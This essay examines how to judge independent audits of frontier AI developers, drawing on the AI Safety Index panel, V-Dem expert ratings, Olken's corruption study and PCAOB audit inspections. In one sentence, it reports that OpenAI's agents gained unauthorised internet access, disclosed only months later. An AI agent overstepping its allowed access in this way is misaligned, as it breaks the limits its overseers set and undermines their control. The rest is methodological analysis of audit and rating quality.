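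All five companies that answered the survey ranked above all four that didn't. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, but panellists may also give higher grades simply because they have more to read. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh, though panellists also criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

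Mistral says the framework doesn't suit how it develops models, which users can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a developer prevents users from training the safeguards out of a model. But it doesn't explain the F in governance, since a company can publish a whistleblowing policy no matter how it releases its models.

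Some of the index's findings don't depend on the panel's opinion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Unlike a grade such as a C+, that finding can be checked by comparing the old and new versions of the companies' frameworks.

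### What the panel learns about outside testing

One indicator covers something close to an audit of a company's safety tests. It records whether the company commissions independent experts to verify that its tests for dangerous capabilities were accurate and properly run, and to judge how it interpreted the results. The institute looks for the reviewers' names, their conflicts of interest, their access to logs, their right to repeat tests, and whether they published without redactions. All nine entries read "Not Mentioned".

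Anthropic's entry is debatable because it leaves out a critical review of the company's February Risk Report that METR published in May, before the panel received its sheets. The index's comments on safety frameworks also credit Anthropic for providing for external reviews of such reports. The entry concerns one model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the staff may have had good reason to leave METR's review out. But one panellist wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", and anyone who relied on the sheet would probably have concluded the same.

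The other indicator covers outside testing before a model's release. It considers how independent the testers are in their affiliation, choice of methods, access and freedom to publish. For this edition, the institute added survey questions about the testers' financial ties to the developer, their commercial dependence on it and any role in its governance.

OpenAI gave the fullest answers. It listed the US and UK government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it or material commercial dependence on it. Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, which tested GPT-5.5, appear only on its list of evaluators without governance ties, which is relevant to reading Apollo's forthcoming reports on OpenAI. OpenAI also disclosed that no outside tester had continuous access for more than three weeks, and that staff across the company were using the model before the tests finished.

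Other companies disclosed less. Google DeepMind said it pays its testers regardless of their conclusions and has the final say over its published summaries of their findings. Anthropic named the UK institute as a tester but didn't specify whether the two had financial ties. Meta named eight organisations, including Scale AI, in which it had bought a 49% stake in 2025, but gave no information about their independence.

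### What a panel can and cannot judge

An expert who knows about Meta's stake will read that entry differently from someone who doesn't. Experts can also notice that a test is missing from a long technical document about a model, which a layperson who has never heard of the test is unlikely to do. The panel observed, for example, that no company had run a human uplift trial on the models in the index. Such a trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with the model's help and how well others do it without.

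Comparing companies can reveal alternatives that a report on one company cannot. OpenAI's outside tests came after broad internal use of the model, whereas Meta told the institute that its outside tests finished before broad internal use began. This suggests that OpenAI's order was avoidable. Similar comparisons would help with audits. If one developer lets its auditor disclose redactions and another forbids it, the second has to explain why it can't do the same.

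The panel can't check whether the documents are true, and the institute says it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. The panel graded OpenAI on evidence that ended on 3 June. OpenAI's agents had already gained unauthorised internet access by then, but the company revealed this only in August, so even a larger panel could not have taken it into account. The panellists gave OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment, and the institute ranked it first in that domain.

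### The arithmetic of averaging

Averaging a panel's scores reduces the errors of individual experts, but not the errors they all share. An expert may misread a table or grade more strictly than the others. Such errors partly cancel out, because some experts score an audit higher than it deserves and others lower. But if the published report left out a failed test, the omission pushes every score in the same direction, so averaging doesn't correct for it.

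Let b be the typical size of the shared error and e the typical size of each private error, both measured as standard deviations, and assume that all the errors are independent of one another. The average of n scores then has

error variance = b² + e²/n

The typical error of the average is the square root of this. If b = 0.5 and e = 1 grade point (invented but plausible values), the sum for seven experts is 0.25 + 1/7 = 0.39, so the typical error is 0.63 grade points, or about two steps on the letter scale.

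| Number of experts | Typical error, b = 0.5 | Typical error, b = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 28 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Adding 21 experts to a panel of seven reduces the typical error from 0.63 to 0.53, and no number of experts can bring it below 0.5. Halving the shared error helps more, as it would reduce the original seven's typical error to 0.45. With b = 0.5, these seven experts are only as accurate as about three whose errors are completely independent, and an unlimited panel would be only as accurate as five.

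Publishing the spread of the panellists' scores would not reveal the shared error. If the published documents lead all seven to score an audit 0.5 too high, the differences between their scores stay the same. A statistician who looked only at those differences would estimate the error of the average at e/√n, or 0.38 in this example, when it is 0.63. Close agreement between experts therefore shows that their private errors are small, but they may still share a large one.

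If the whole panel is too strict with every audit, it does little harm because the ranking stays the same. Shared errors that favour a particular developer or auditor do change the ranking, and there are at least three likely sources of such errors in AI.

The first is the documents, as the OpenAI example shows. Another is that specialists in AI safety know one another and have often worked at the same places. Maharaj and Krueger are both core members of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and Krueger was the founding research director of the UK AI Security Institute. Nothing suggests that this affected any developer's grades. But if the panel graded audits, it would have to grade the UK institute's work, and Krueger's former role there would be a direct tie.

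An auditor's reputation can also bias a whole panel. Experts who respect METR may assume that a thinly supported passage in one of its reports rests on solid work. They may usually be right, but then they are grading METR's past work rather than the audit itself. A reader who already knows METR's reputation learns nothing from such a grade.

### How V-Dem handles disagreement

Political scientists have worked on these problems for longer. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate features of government that nobody can measure directly, such as how freely the opposition can organise. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 5,000 country experts have contributed to the data. According to *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, around five experts independently rate each country in each year.

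Most of the experts know only one country or a few, which makes a simple average of their ratings risky. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, warn that the average can be inaccurate because experts differ in how much they know and in how they understand the scale. One expert's "mostly free" may be another's "somewhat restricted". If strict experts happen to rate one country and lenient ones another, the second will look more democratic even if the two are identical.

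To tell whether a low rating reflects a strict expert or the country itself, V-Dem has experts rate some of the same cases. Some experts also rate countries outside their main field, over a long period or for a few years. Many rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented countries. Everyone who reads a vignette has the same facts, so two experts who rate it differently must be using the scale differently or making a mistake. An expert who consistently rates vignettes lower than the others do is probably strict.

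The project then fits a statistical model to all the ratings. The model treats the true level of, say, press freedom as a hidden number. Each expert perceives that number with some random error and compares it with personal cut-offs between the answer categories. A strict expert has high cut-offs and so gives a top rating to fewer countries. The model estimates each expert's cut-offs and reliability together with the hidden numbers, and gives more weight to more reliable experts.

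The result includes a best estimate and a range of uncertainty, which V-Dem calls a credible region. A country that moves from 0.61 to 0.63 with a range of 0.55 to 0.69 hasn't clearly changed. V-Dem also releases datasets of individual coders' ratings, so other researchers can fit a different model. The Future of Life Institute publishes neither a range nor the individual grades.

The model estimates an expert's reliability from how closely their ratings follow the pattern of the others', which is a serious weakness for judging audits. If six experts trust a misleading report and the seventh rightly and repeatedly disagrees, the model will treat the seventh as less reliable and give that person's ratings less weight. V-Dem's methods correct for differences in strictness and for individual experts' errors, but they do little about an error that most experts share.

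### A panel for AI audits

A panel that scored audits should give at least two scores, one for how likely the auditor was to find a serious problem and one for how free it was to report what it found. With a single grade, readers could not tell an unskilled auditor from a timid one. The panel should soon have audits to score regularly, because Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 and to publish a redacted copy of the report.

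No member would have time to read every audit closely, so the organisers would have to divide the work, and would then have V-Dem's problem that some raters are stricter than others. Suppose Lena gives audit X a 3.0 and Omar gives audit Y a 2.3. Both have also scored the same ten vignettes. One reads, "The auditor had two weeks with one model, asked for the monitoring logs, was refused, and disclosed the refusal." Lena's vignette scores average 3.0 and Omar's 2.0, while the panel's average is 2.5, so Lena is about half a point lenient and Omar about half a point strict. Correcting for this gives X a 2.5 and Y a 2.8, which puts Y ahead of X.

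A full V-Dem model would be too elaborate for a panel of seven members rating a dozen audits. V-Dem spent over $4.5 million on its system between 2010 and 2016, and it estimates each expert's cut-offs from a vast number of ratings. The panel could estimate only a single rough strictness figure for each member. It could still publish the range of scores for each audit, without names, at almost no cost.

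To reduce the shared error, panellists need evidence that the public doesn't have. Under a confidentiality agreement, they could read the contract, the unredacted report and the working papers. METR's assessment of Anthropic would be an obvious first case, because Anthropic's worry about competitors applies much less to a few people reading the redacted evidence in a supervised room. The developer would need the right to remove secrets from the panel's comments, but shouldn't be able to approve the scores.

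The panellists should score each audit twice, first from the published report and then from the working papers. The difference would show how far the published report had misled them. If scores typically moved half a point up or down, readers would have a rough idea of how much to trust panels that see only public documents, including the AI Safety Index's panel. Organisers could also hide the auditor's name in the first round to limit the effect of its reputation, though specialists would often guess who it was.

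Panel members would have to disclose their ties to auditors and developers, including jobs, grants, shares, joint papers, and any hope of working for either. Members with a close tie to an audit's auditor or developer should not score it. Because the field is so small, this could exclude most of the obvious candidates, which is a reason to include outsiders such as financial auditors or nuclear inspectors.

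Outsiders would understand less about AI and make larger private errors, but they would be less likely to share the specialists' assumptions. Suppose the panel has four AI specialists and three outsiders, and each group has a shared error of 0.5 that is independent of the other group's. Even if the outsiders' private errors are 1.5 and the specialists' are 1, the typical error of the panel's average is 0.59, compared with 0.63 for a panel of seven specialists. The gain disappears if both groups rely on the same misleading report, so the outsiders need the working papers too.

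These measures would reduce the shared error, but the panel still wouldn't know how much remained. To find out, it would need some audits whose quality was known from evidence other than expert opinion. For example, if another tester had repeated an auditor's work and found serious problems that the auditor missed, the organisers could include that audit among the others and see whether the panel gave it a low score. Vignettes can't provide this check, because the only right answer to an invented case is the one its writers intended. Researchers also still dispute whether expert ratings of real countries match events.

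## Corruption and democracy: perceptions compared with records

To learn how far to trust people's opinions of audits, a researcher would have to compare them with a separate measure of the same audits' quality. Nobody seems to have done this for AI audits, but researchers have compared opinions with records for two other things that are hard to observe, theft from public works and the decline of democracy. The economist Benjamin Olken compared people's opinions about theft with a good physical measurement of it. Political scientists still disagree about whether the records or the raters are closer to the truth about democracy.

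### Measuring theft from village roads

Olken (2009), in *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, studied 477 villages in East and Central Java that built small roads of rock, sand and gravel under a national programme in 2003 and 2004. A typical road cost about $8,800. A village committee received the money, bought the materials and hired the workers. Its members could steal by overstating the prices and wages they had paid, or by claiming for gravel and labour they had never bought.

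Each committee had to file accounts, and Olken's team independently estimated what the road had actually cost. Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points along the road and measured the rock, sand and gravel in them. They multiplied the amounts per square metre by the road's area to get the totals. Surveyors collected three to five price quotes for each material in neighbouring villages, without telling suppliers that they were asking about a road project, and asked workers what they had earned on the project.

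Some sand blows off trucks without anybody stealing it. To allow for such losses, the team built four test roads from measured quantities and then checked how much material their method could find again. Olken defined the missing spending as

missing spending = ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated cost)

The average was 0.24. A village at that average would report $8,800 for a road that cost about $6,920, so about 21% of the reported money would be unaccounted for. The allowance for lost sand affects the average but hardly changes the differences between villages, which Olken mainly relied on.

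### What villagers noticed

In early 2004, interviewers asked 3,691 villagers how likely they thought it was that the road project involved diversion of money or "corruption, collusion, and nepotism". About 64% answered "none", 27% chose an answer from "low" to "very high", and 9% did not answer. Olken counted the missing answers as suspicion, which brought the total to 36%, because many of these people seemed uncomfortable saying there was corruption.

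The interviewers also asked about corruption involving Indonesia's president. All the villagers were rating the same person, so differences in their answers revealed how harsh or cautious each was in general, much as V-Dem's vignettes do for its experts. Once Olken adjusted for this, their suspicions of corruption in the road project matched the missing money more closely. The link was equally strong after he also adjusted for what they thought of the village head and others, so they weren't just repeating their general opinion of local officials.

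But the link was weak. A 10% increase in missing spending was associated with only a 0.8% increase in the chance that a villager suspected corruption. Olken estimated that about 33% of villagers would suspect corruption on a road with no missing spending, compared with 36% on a road with the average amount missing and 39% on one with twice that amount.

Suppose an official knows that a road project has either nothing missing or twice the average amount missing, and thinks the two equally likely. If one villager suspects theft, the official should raise the probability of theft from 50% to only 54%. To judge correctly 95% of the time, the official would need answers from about 700 villagers, even if their errors were independent. Olken's team interviewed between 6 and 13 in each village.

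Errors in the engineers' estimates could have made the link look weaker than it was. Olken checked by splitting each road's holes and price quotes in half and using one half to correct for errors in the other, which made the link only slightly stronger. A mismatch between the two measures is harder to rule out. The survey question mentioned nepotism, while the engineers measured only missing spending. If a committee gave every paid job to its members' cousins at the normal wage, villagers could truthfully report nepotism on a road with no money missing.

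The villagers were more suspicious where the committee had overstated prices, but overstated quantities had only a small, statistically insignificant effect on their answers. Villagers know what gravel costs, but they can't see how much of it lies under the surface, and even engineers have to measure that carefully. On average, the committees reported prices close to market prices and hid nearly all the missing money by overstating quantities. Olken suggests that officials may have deliberately chosen the kind of theft that villagers were least able to detect.

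### Who suspected theft

Everyone in a village judged the same road, so differences between neighbours' answers could not reflect differences in theft. Men and better-educated people reported more corruption. People reported less if they lived near the project, belonged to social groups that were likely to discuss it, or were related to its leader. By a rough conversion of Olken's estimates, two extra years of schooling changed a villager's answer about as much as going from a road with no theft to one with an average amount.

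A relative of the leader has an obvious reason to deny corruption. It is harder to explain why people living nearby also reported less of it, since they had the best view of the work. Olken can't tell whether they were too trusting or the others too suspicious, because no answer on the scale corresponds to a particular amount of missing money. He also looked for signs that any of these traits made people better at telling which road projects involved corruption, and found none.

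People might have slanted their answers to protect someone or cause trouble. To test this, Olken told a random group that a summary of the answers would be read out at a village meeting, which gave them more reason to slant them. Their answers hardly differed from everyone else's. The test was small, but it suggests that many of the biases were in people's beliefs as well as their answers.

### Judging a reform by opinion

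The villages were also part of an experiment on reducing corruption. In *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Other villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where committees accounted for the money, in some cases with anonymous comment forms. Before that, in practice, only village leaders had taken part in these meetings, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. Olken found that wider participation reduced missing spending on wages but not on materials, which made up three quarters of all spending.

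The 2009 study shows what a researcher would have concluded from the opinion survey alone. The figures are in standard deviations of each measure, so their directions are easier to compare than their sizes.

| Change | Missing spending | Villagers' suspicion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain government audit | Down 0.30 | Down 0.03 to 0.13, mostly not significant |
| Invitations to meetings | Down 0.03, not significant | Close to no change |
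| Invitations and comment forms | Down 0.02, not significant | Up 0.10 to 0.16, mostly not significant |
| From no ethnic mix to the most mixed village | Down about 0.73 | Up 0.65 to 1.0 |

Someone with only the survey might have concluded that audits did little and that comment forms made corruption worse. Olken offers plausible explanations for both results. The audits mainly reduced overstated quantities, which villagers had never noticed, and people may have learned from the comment forms about theft they would otherwise not have heard of. An AI auditor that reports every refusal and redaction could likewise look worse than one that keeps quiet about them.

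In ethnically mixed villages, people were more suspicious although less money was missing. Olken tentatively suggests that they trusted one another less, so more of them went to the meetings and the committees stole less. Attendance was indeed 22% higher there. But only about 9% of the villages had more than a slight ethnic mix, so this result is based on few cases.

### Is democracy declining?

V-Dem classed 42 countries as becoming more autocratic in 2023, up from 11 in 2003 (Science News, *Is U.S. democracy in decline?*). In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) asked whether the raters' mood might explain part of the reported decline in democracy. They looked for indicators that any informed person should agree on, such as whether the ruling party lost an election.

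Little and Meng found little or no decline on most of their indicators of democracy. Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times and made a serious attempt to evade it 60 times, with no clear trend. Governments have jailed more journalists, but murders of journalists have become rarer. An index combining 12 of the indicators was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been. When they weighted countries by population, the index fell from about 2018, but that result depended heavily on India and China.

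Their best argument is based on election results. Undemocratic leaders ban parties, control the media and appoint loyal election officials to stay in power. If more of them were succeeding, ruling parties should be losing less often or winning by larger margins, and they aren't. Subtler methods should also affect election results if they work.

To explain why the experts' ratings fell anyway, Little and Meng use a simple model:

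change in average rating = real change + change in shared bias

A bias that all the experts share doesn't affect comparisons between years if it stays constant. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for strict and lenient experts, but it assumes that each expert's strictness doesn't change over time. If all the experts become stricter because they read more about democratic decline, the ratings fall even if the countries are no less democratic. News coverage of democratic decline did increase, though Little and Meng accept that a real decline could also cause that.

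*What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), a later reply to critics, agrees that some countries are becoming less democratic but argues that the existing evidence doesn't establish a large worldwide decline.

### What the counts leave out

Ten political scientists, including leading members of V-Dem, answered them in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024). They argue that elected leaders now tend to weaken democracy gradually, by pressuring courts, the press and civil society. Elections still take place and opposition parties still win seats, so indicators that mostly concern elections can remain high.

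Many of Little and Meng's indicators are also easy to score well on. One scale of legislative competitiveness has seven categories, and the bottom five all describe countries where the opposition holds no seats, so a government in the top category could do a great deal of damage before its score fell. Other indicators can improve while democracy weakens. Ecuador's president Rafael Correa abolished term limits to seek a third term, but Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey while centralising power. A researcher who counts term limits as a democratic gain would record an improvement in Turkey.

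People can agree perfectly on a fact and still be measuring the wrong thing. Knutsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of calling a country democratic if its name includes "democratic", which would make North Korea a democracy. Counting also takes more judgement than it seems to. In one of the election datasets that Little and Meng used, two coders working on the same case agreed 83% of the time on average, but only 58% of the time on the indicator with the least agreement.

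None of this fully answers the argument from election results. Both accounts could be right if governments had become less popular while cheating more. Suppose governments would now lose half of all fair elections, but manipulation reduces that to a third. They would then lose as often as in an earlier period when they were more popular and cheated less. Little and Meng raise this possibility but say they know of no evidence for it.

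In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024) used observable facts to predict the scores in three well-known democracy indices. The predicted scores began to fall later, and fell less, than those in some of the original indices. The researchers conclude that the average level of democracy has stayed the same or fallen modestly.

### Testing the raters for shared gloom

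Knutsen and colleagues tested V-Dem's ratings for the bias that Little and Meng suspect. They reasoned that general pessimism should lower the scores of most countries and most aspects of democracy. But between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries clearly declined, 11 clearly improved and more than 100 showed no clear change. Scores for free expression and civil society fell more often than scores for elections. This is good evidence against a large, general bias, but weaker evidence against a small one, which could lower the world average slightly without causing a clear decline in any single country.

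They also checked whether experts had lowered their earlier ratings, which V-Dem allows. From 2019 on, fewer than 1.4% had changed any of the scores examined, and those who did were not consistently more pessimistic. But an expert can become stricter about new events without revising old scores.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, ran an experiment with 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half of them, chosen at random, answered a question about the world before they rated trends in their own country. If pessimism about the world affects how experts judge individual countries, this group should have rated those trends more negatively.

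Experts who had first thought about world democracy rated democracy in their own countries an average of 0.04 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rated the trend in their country's restaurant quality 0.08 lower, and that difference was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that experts can keep world trends from influencing their ratings of the subject they know best. But the confidence interval for democracy runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so an effect as large as the one on restaurants remains possible. Both groups had also lived through years of news about democratic decline, and changing the order of two questions can't remove the influence of that news.

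The paper then compares the experts' outlook with the ratings they had already given V-Dem. Among experts on the same country, someone neutral about the world's past decade would have recorded a change about 0.03 more positive than someone with the group's average pessimism. The paper calls this relationship small, and it is small relative to the whole scale, but the average decline in these experts' liberal democracy ratings was also only 0.03. If pessimism about the world caused that whole difference, it would be enough to explain the average decline. The correlation can't show that pessimism was the cause, because an expert who sees democracy failing at home may conclude that it is failing elsewhere.

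Five of the paper's six authors had signed the reply to Little and Meng, so they had a stake in the result. They registered most of their analyses in advance, which limited their freedom to choose analyses that favored their position, and Little and Meng commented on the research design.

### When opinions are good evidence

The two cases suggest that opinions about an audit would be informative if the raters can see what they are rating, they don't share the same errors, nobody gains by shaping their impressions, and whatever remains hidden is too minor to change the verdict.

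Most people who rate an AI audit see only the published report, often redacted, and whatever the parties disclose about the terms. Outsiders can judge the terms, like the price of gravel, by comparing one agreement with another. Within a day, commentators noticed that OpenAI's assessors would have less access than Sam Altman had promised. Outsiders have more trouble judging how hard the auditor looked and whether it read the evidence sensibly, just as the depth of the gravel is harder to judge than its price. Being close to the work doesn't necessarily help, as the Javanese neighbours and the productivity polls at Anthropic showed.

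Raters who depend on the same report share its omissions, and their standards may also shift together. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, a panel might grade audits more harshly than it would have in June, even if the auditors were working just as well. The organisers could test for this by including the same old audit report, without names or dates, in each year's batch. If its score fell, the panel would have become stricter. Since 2020, V-Dem has tried to keep its raters' standards consistent in a related way, by asking new experts who rate recent years to also rate selected dates back to 1900.

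The developer in an AI audit wants to reassure customers and officials, and the auditor wants to look rigorous without losing its access, so both gain from a good impression. If readers reward generous terms, a developer could offer them but give the auditor less help where nobody is looking, for instance by answering requests slowly or sending staff who know little. Nobody has shown that a developer does this, but it would be like a contractor charging honest prices for gravel that was never delivered.

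The amount hidden from readers varies a great deal between audits. It was small in METR's spring 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* and large in its November assessment of Anthropic, so a reader's opinion of the spring report is more reliable. But readers know how much was hidden only because METR disclosed it, so they have to trust the auditor even when deciding whether to rely on their own impressions.

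AI audits rarely meet all four conditions. A survey of informed readers could still show fairly well whether an audit's terms left the auditor free to report, but it would be poor evidence of whether the auditor had missed a serious problem. A count of complaints would also be poor evidence of that, because people can complain only about what they notice.

### What records leave out

Records also have gaps, and lawful ties are among the hardest things to find in them. The committee that hired only cousins would pass the engineers' inspection. An assessor who hopes to work for the developer next year may resolve every doubt in its favor without receiving a payment or breaking a rule. In its Hugging Face report, METR disclosed a worry about future invitations that a log or bank statement would not have shown.

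Audit records also contain little about questions that nobody asked. The logs show which tests the auditor ran, and a back-check can show whether it ran them properly, but an auditor can do accurate work on too narrow a question. For example, even complete transcripts of the Hugging Face attack would not have led METR to assess OpenAI's safeguards, which were out of scope. An expert who reads the list of questions can notice that one is missing. Expert opinion is well suited to this part of judging an AI audit because it requires knowledge of the field but no access to secret evidence.

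Simple counts would be as easy to satisfy as some of the democracy indicators. If a rating depended only on whether a company had an outside auditor, any company with one would get full marks, and could then halve the auditor's access without losing a point. Counting interviews would be more demanding, but a developer could arrange 40 interviews with people who had never worked on the dangerous model. Someone would still have to judge whether the auditor had spoken to the right people.

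## US financial audits: inspectors reading the auditors' working papers

In US financial auditing, a public body employs inspectors to judge whether auditors checked the right things. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to replace the profession's self-regulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's five members and approves its budget. The companies and brokers whose audits the board oversees fund it through a levy, so audit firms don't choose or pay their inspector.

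The inspectors read working papers, which readers of an audit report never see. In 2024 they examined parts of more than 800 audits by 171 firms, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). By comparison, Rajgopal and colleagues collected 294 enforcement releases and lawsuits covering 39 years of alleged violations. Inspectors can review an audit's working papers even if nobody suspects a problem.

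### How an inspection works

Every year, the PCAOB inspects each firm that audits more than 100 public companies. It inspects smaller firms at least every three years. According to its *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors choose which audits to examine and which parts of each, and the firm has no say. They choose most audits based on risk, looking for large or complicated items, accounts that are more likely to contain an error, and areas where they have often found faults. They choose others at random.

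They then read the working papers for the chosen parts and interview the staff who did the work. They may also read news articles, press releases and the company's calls with investors, as a board member explained in the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*.

Suppose a company values a warehouse of unsold phones at $50 million. Its auditor should test that estimate, so the inspector looks in the file for evidence that the auditor questioned the assumed selling price and checked that the sales data were complete. A note that the figure seemed reasonable after a talk with management would not be enough. The PCAOB's examples from 2024 include auditors who relied on reports from a company's computer system without testing whether the reports were accurate, and auditors who did not revise their first assessment of a risk after finding evidence against it.

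When inspectors suspect a fault, they discuss it with the firm and may read more working papers. If the firm doesn't satisfy them, they describe the fault in a written comment form, and the firm can reply. The firm later sees a draft of the four-part inspection report and has 30 days to dispute it with the board. The firm can then ask the SEC to review the final findings.

| Part | Contents | What the public sees |
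| --- | --- | --- |
| I.A | Audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence | The fault, with a letter in place of the company's name and usually its industry |
| I.B | Other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules | The fault |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of independence rules, including those the firm reported itself | The fault |
| II | Weaknesses in the firm's quality control | Nothing, unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months |

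The law keeps the comment forms, the firm's replies and the draft report confidential. An investor can learn that a firm had three badly supported opinions, but not whether any of them concerned a company the investor owns shares in.

Part II of a report is secret, but the board can publish its criticism if the firm's response falls short, which gives firms a reason to fix weaknesses quickly. In 2024 the board ruled on firms' responses to 101 reports and found about 66% fully satisfactory. In September it published parts of two earlier reports because the responses fell short (PCAOB, 2026).

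Part I.C mostly concerns independence in appearance, since it covers circumstances such as a banned service or a financial tie to a client. It might not show that an auditor softened a conclusion to please a client. An inspector could notice this by comparing memos, if the firm had kept both a junior employee's memo that raised a problem and the final memo that left it out.

### Unsupported opinions and wrong opinions

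The most widely used figure from these reports is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding. This finding means the auditor lacked the evidence for its opinion, but the company's accounts may still be correct. For example, if the phones in the warehouse do sell for $50 million, an auditor who never tested that estimate was right by luck. After a finding, audit firms often do the missing work, which sometimes confirms the opinion and sometimes uncovers an error the company has to correct.

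Inspectors usually can't tell which it will be, because they see the papers the auditor kept and whatever the company has made public but have no direct access to the company's managers or books.

Doxey and colleagues argue that US audit opinions are far more accurate than the inspection results suggest. In 2023 inspectors made Part I.A findings in 46% of the audits they examined, a rate that the PCAOB's then chair called "unacceptably high". Yet since 2007 serious corrections of published accounts have been rare relative to the 5% risk of misstatement that auditors commonly use as a threshold. The market value lost around the announcement of such corrections was only about 0.025% of the market's average value in a year.

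This is a good reason not to treat 46% as the share of wrong opinions. But companies correct only the errors that someone discovers, and a weak audit makes discovery less likely. The two measures also differ, because inspectors check whether the auditor did the work that would have found a problem, while corrections count some of the problems the auditor missed.

### Deficiency rates since 2020

The Big Four firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. Their combined Part I.A rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The rate has since fallen steeply. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the newest figures, which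 the PCAOB published on 13 August 2026.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse. In 2024, the rate was about 61% among small firms outside the global networks, compared with about 39% across all the firms inspected, which was down from 46% in 2023. Brokerage firms have separate audits. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of those they examined in 2025.

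None of these rates is an estimate for all audits, because inspectors pick the ones where they expect problems. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, of which 200 are risky and 800 are routine. If 40% of the risky audits and 10% of the routine ones are deficient, the firm has 160 deficient audits, or 16%. If inspectors examine 40 risky audits and 10 routine ones, they can expect to find 17 deficient ones out of 50, or 34%. If they examine 25 of each the next year, the rate will drop to about 25%, although the firm's work hasn't changed.

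The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* likewise warns that results may not be comparable between firms or years. The Center represents the audit industry and has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it.

The audits picked at random come closer to an estimate of how common Part I.A findings are. From 2022 to 2024, they made up 16% to 21% of the audits examined at firms inspected annually. In 2024, about 19% of them had a Part I.A finding, compared with 37% of the audits chosen for risk. In 2023, the rates were almost the same, at 39% for the random picks and 40% for the audits chosen for risk.

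Even the rate of findings among randomly selected audits has weaknesses. The samples are small, since a fifth of the 312 audits examined at the six largest firms in 2024 would be only about 60. Inspectors also read only parts of each audit, so an audit without a finding may still have a serious gap in a part they didn't read.

### Outside signs of a deficient audit

Researchers can rarely see working papers, so they judge audit quality by proxies, which are public facts they expect to correlate with it. *Do practitioner assessments agree with academic proxies for audit quality* (Aobdia, 2019) tested 15 proxies against two confidential sets of inspection results, one from the PCAOB and one from audit firms' internal inspections, in which a firm's own people review their colleagues' files.

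Only three proxies had a significant association with both sets:

- whether the company later had to correct its accounts
- whether its reported earnings reached or just passed zero, which can be a sign that managers nudged a small loss into a profit and the auditor let it pass
- the audit fee, a rough indication of how much work the auditor did

The other 12 did not agree with both. In an earlier version of the study, Aobdia found that audits were more likely to have Part I findings when the auditor had warned that the company might not survive, even though researchers had often used such warnings as a proxy for a strict audit. He explains this as a disclaimer effect, in which an auditor who has already warned investors may feel protected and do less of the remaining work.

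All the public proxies combined predicted the inspectors' findings poorly. Aobdia suggests this is because most of them depend on the company as well as the auditor. For example, a careful company will have few errors to correct even if its auditor is lazy.

The inspection results are an imperfect benchmark. Inspectors can know that a company has corrected its accounts before they open the file, and this may lead them to search harder, which would make corrected accounts look like a better proxy than they are. The low overall agreement is harder to dismiss. Readers of AI audits also rely on proxies, such as the length of a report, the number of criticisms or the auditor's reputation.

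### Whether inspections improve later audits

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) uses share prices to test whether PCAOB oversight made companies' financial reports more credible to investors. When a company announces unexpectedly high or low earnings, its share price should move more if investors believe the figures. Oversight began at different times for different companies, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended, so the researchers could separate its effect from general changes in the market. They found that investors responded more strongly to earnings news after oversight began.

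Share prices are objective data, but here they reflect what investors believed. Audits may have improved, or investors may have trusted them more just because an inspector now existed. The study is therefore stronger evidence that inspections made accounts more credible than that they made audits more thorough.

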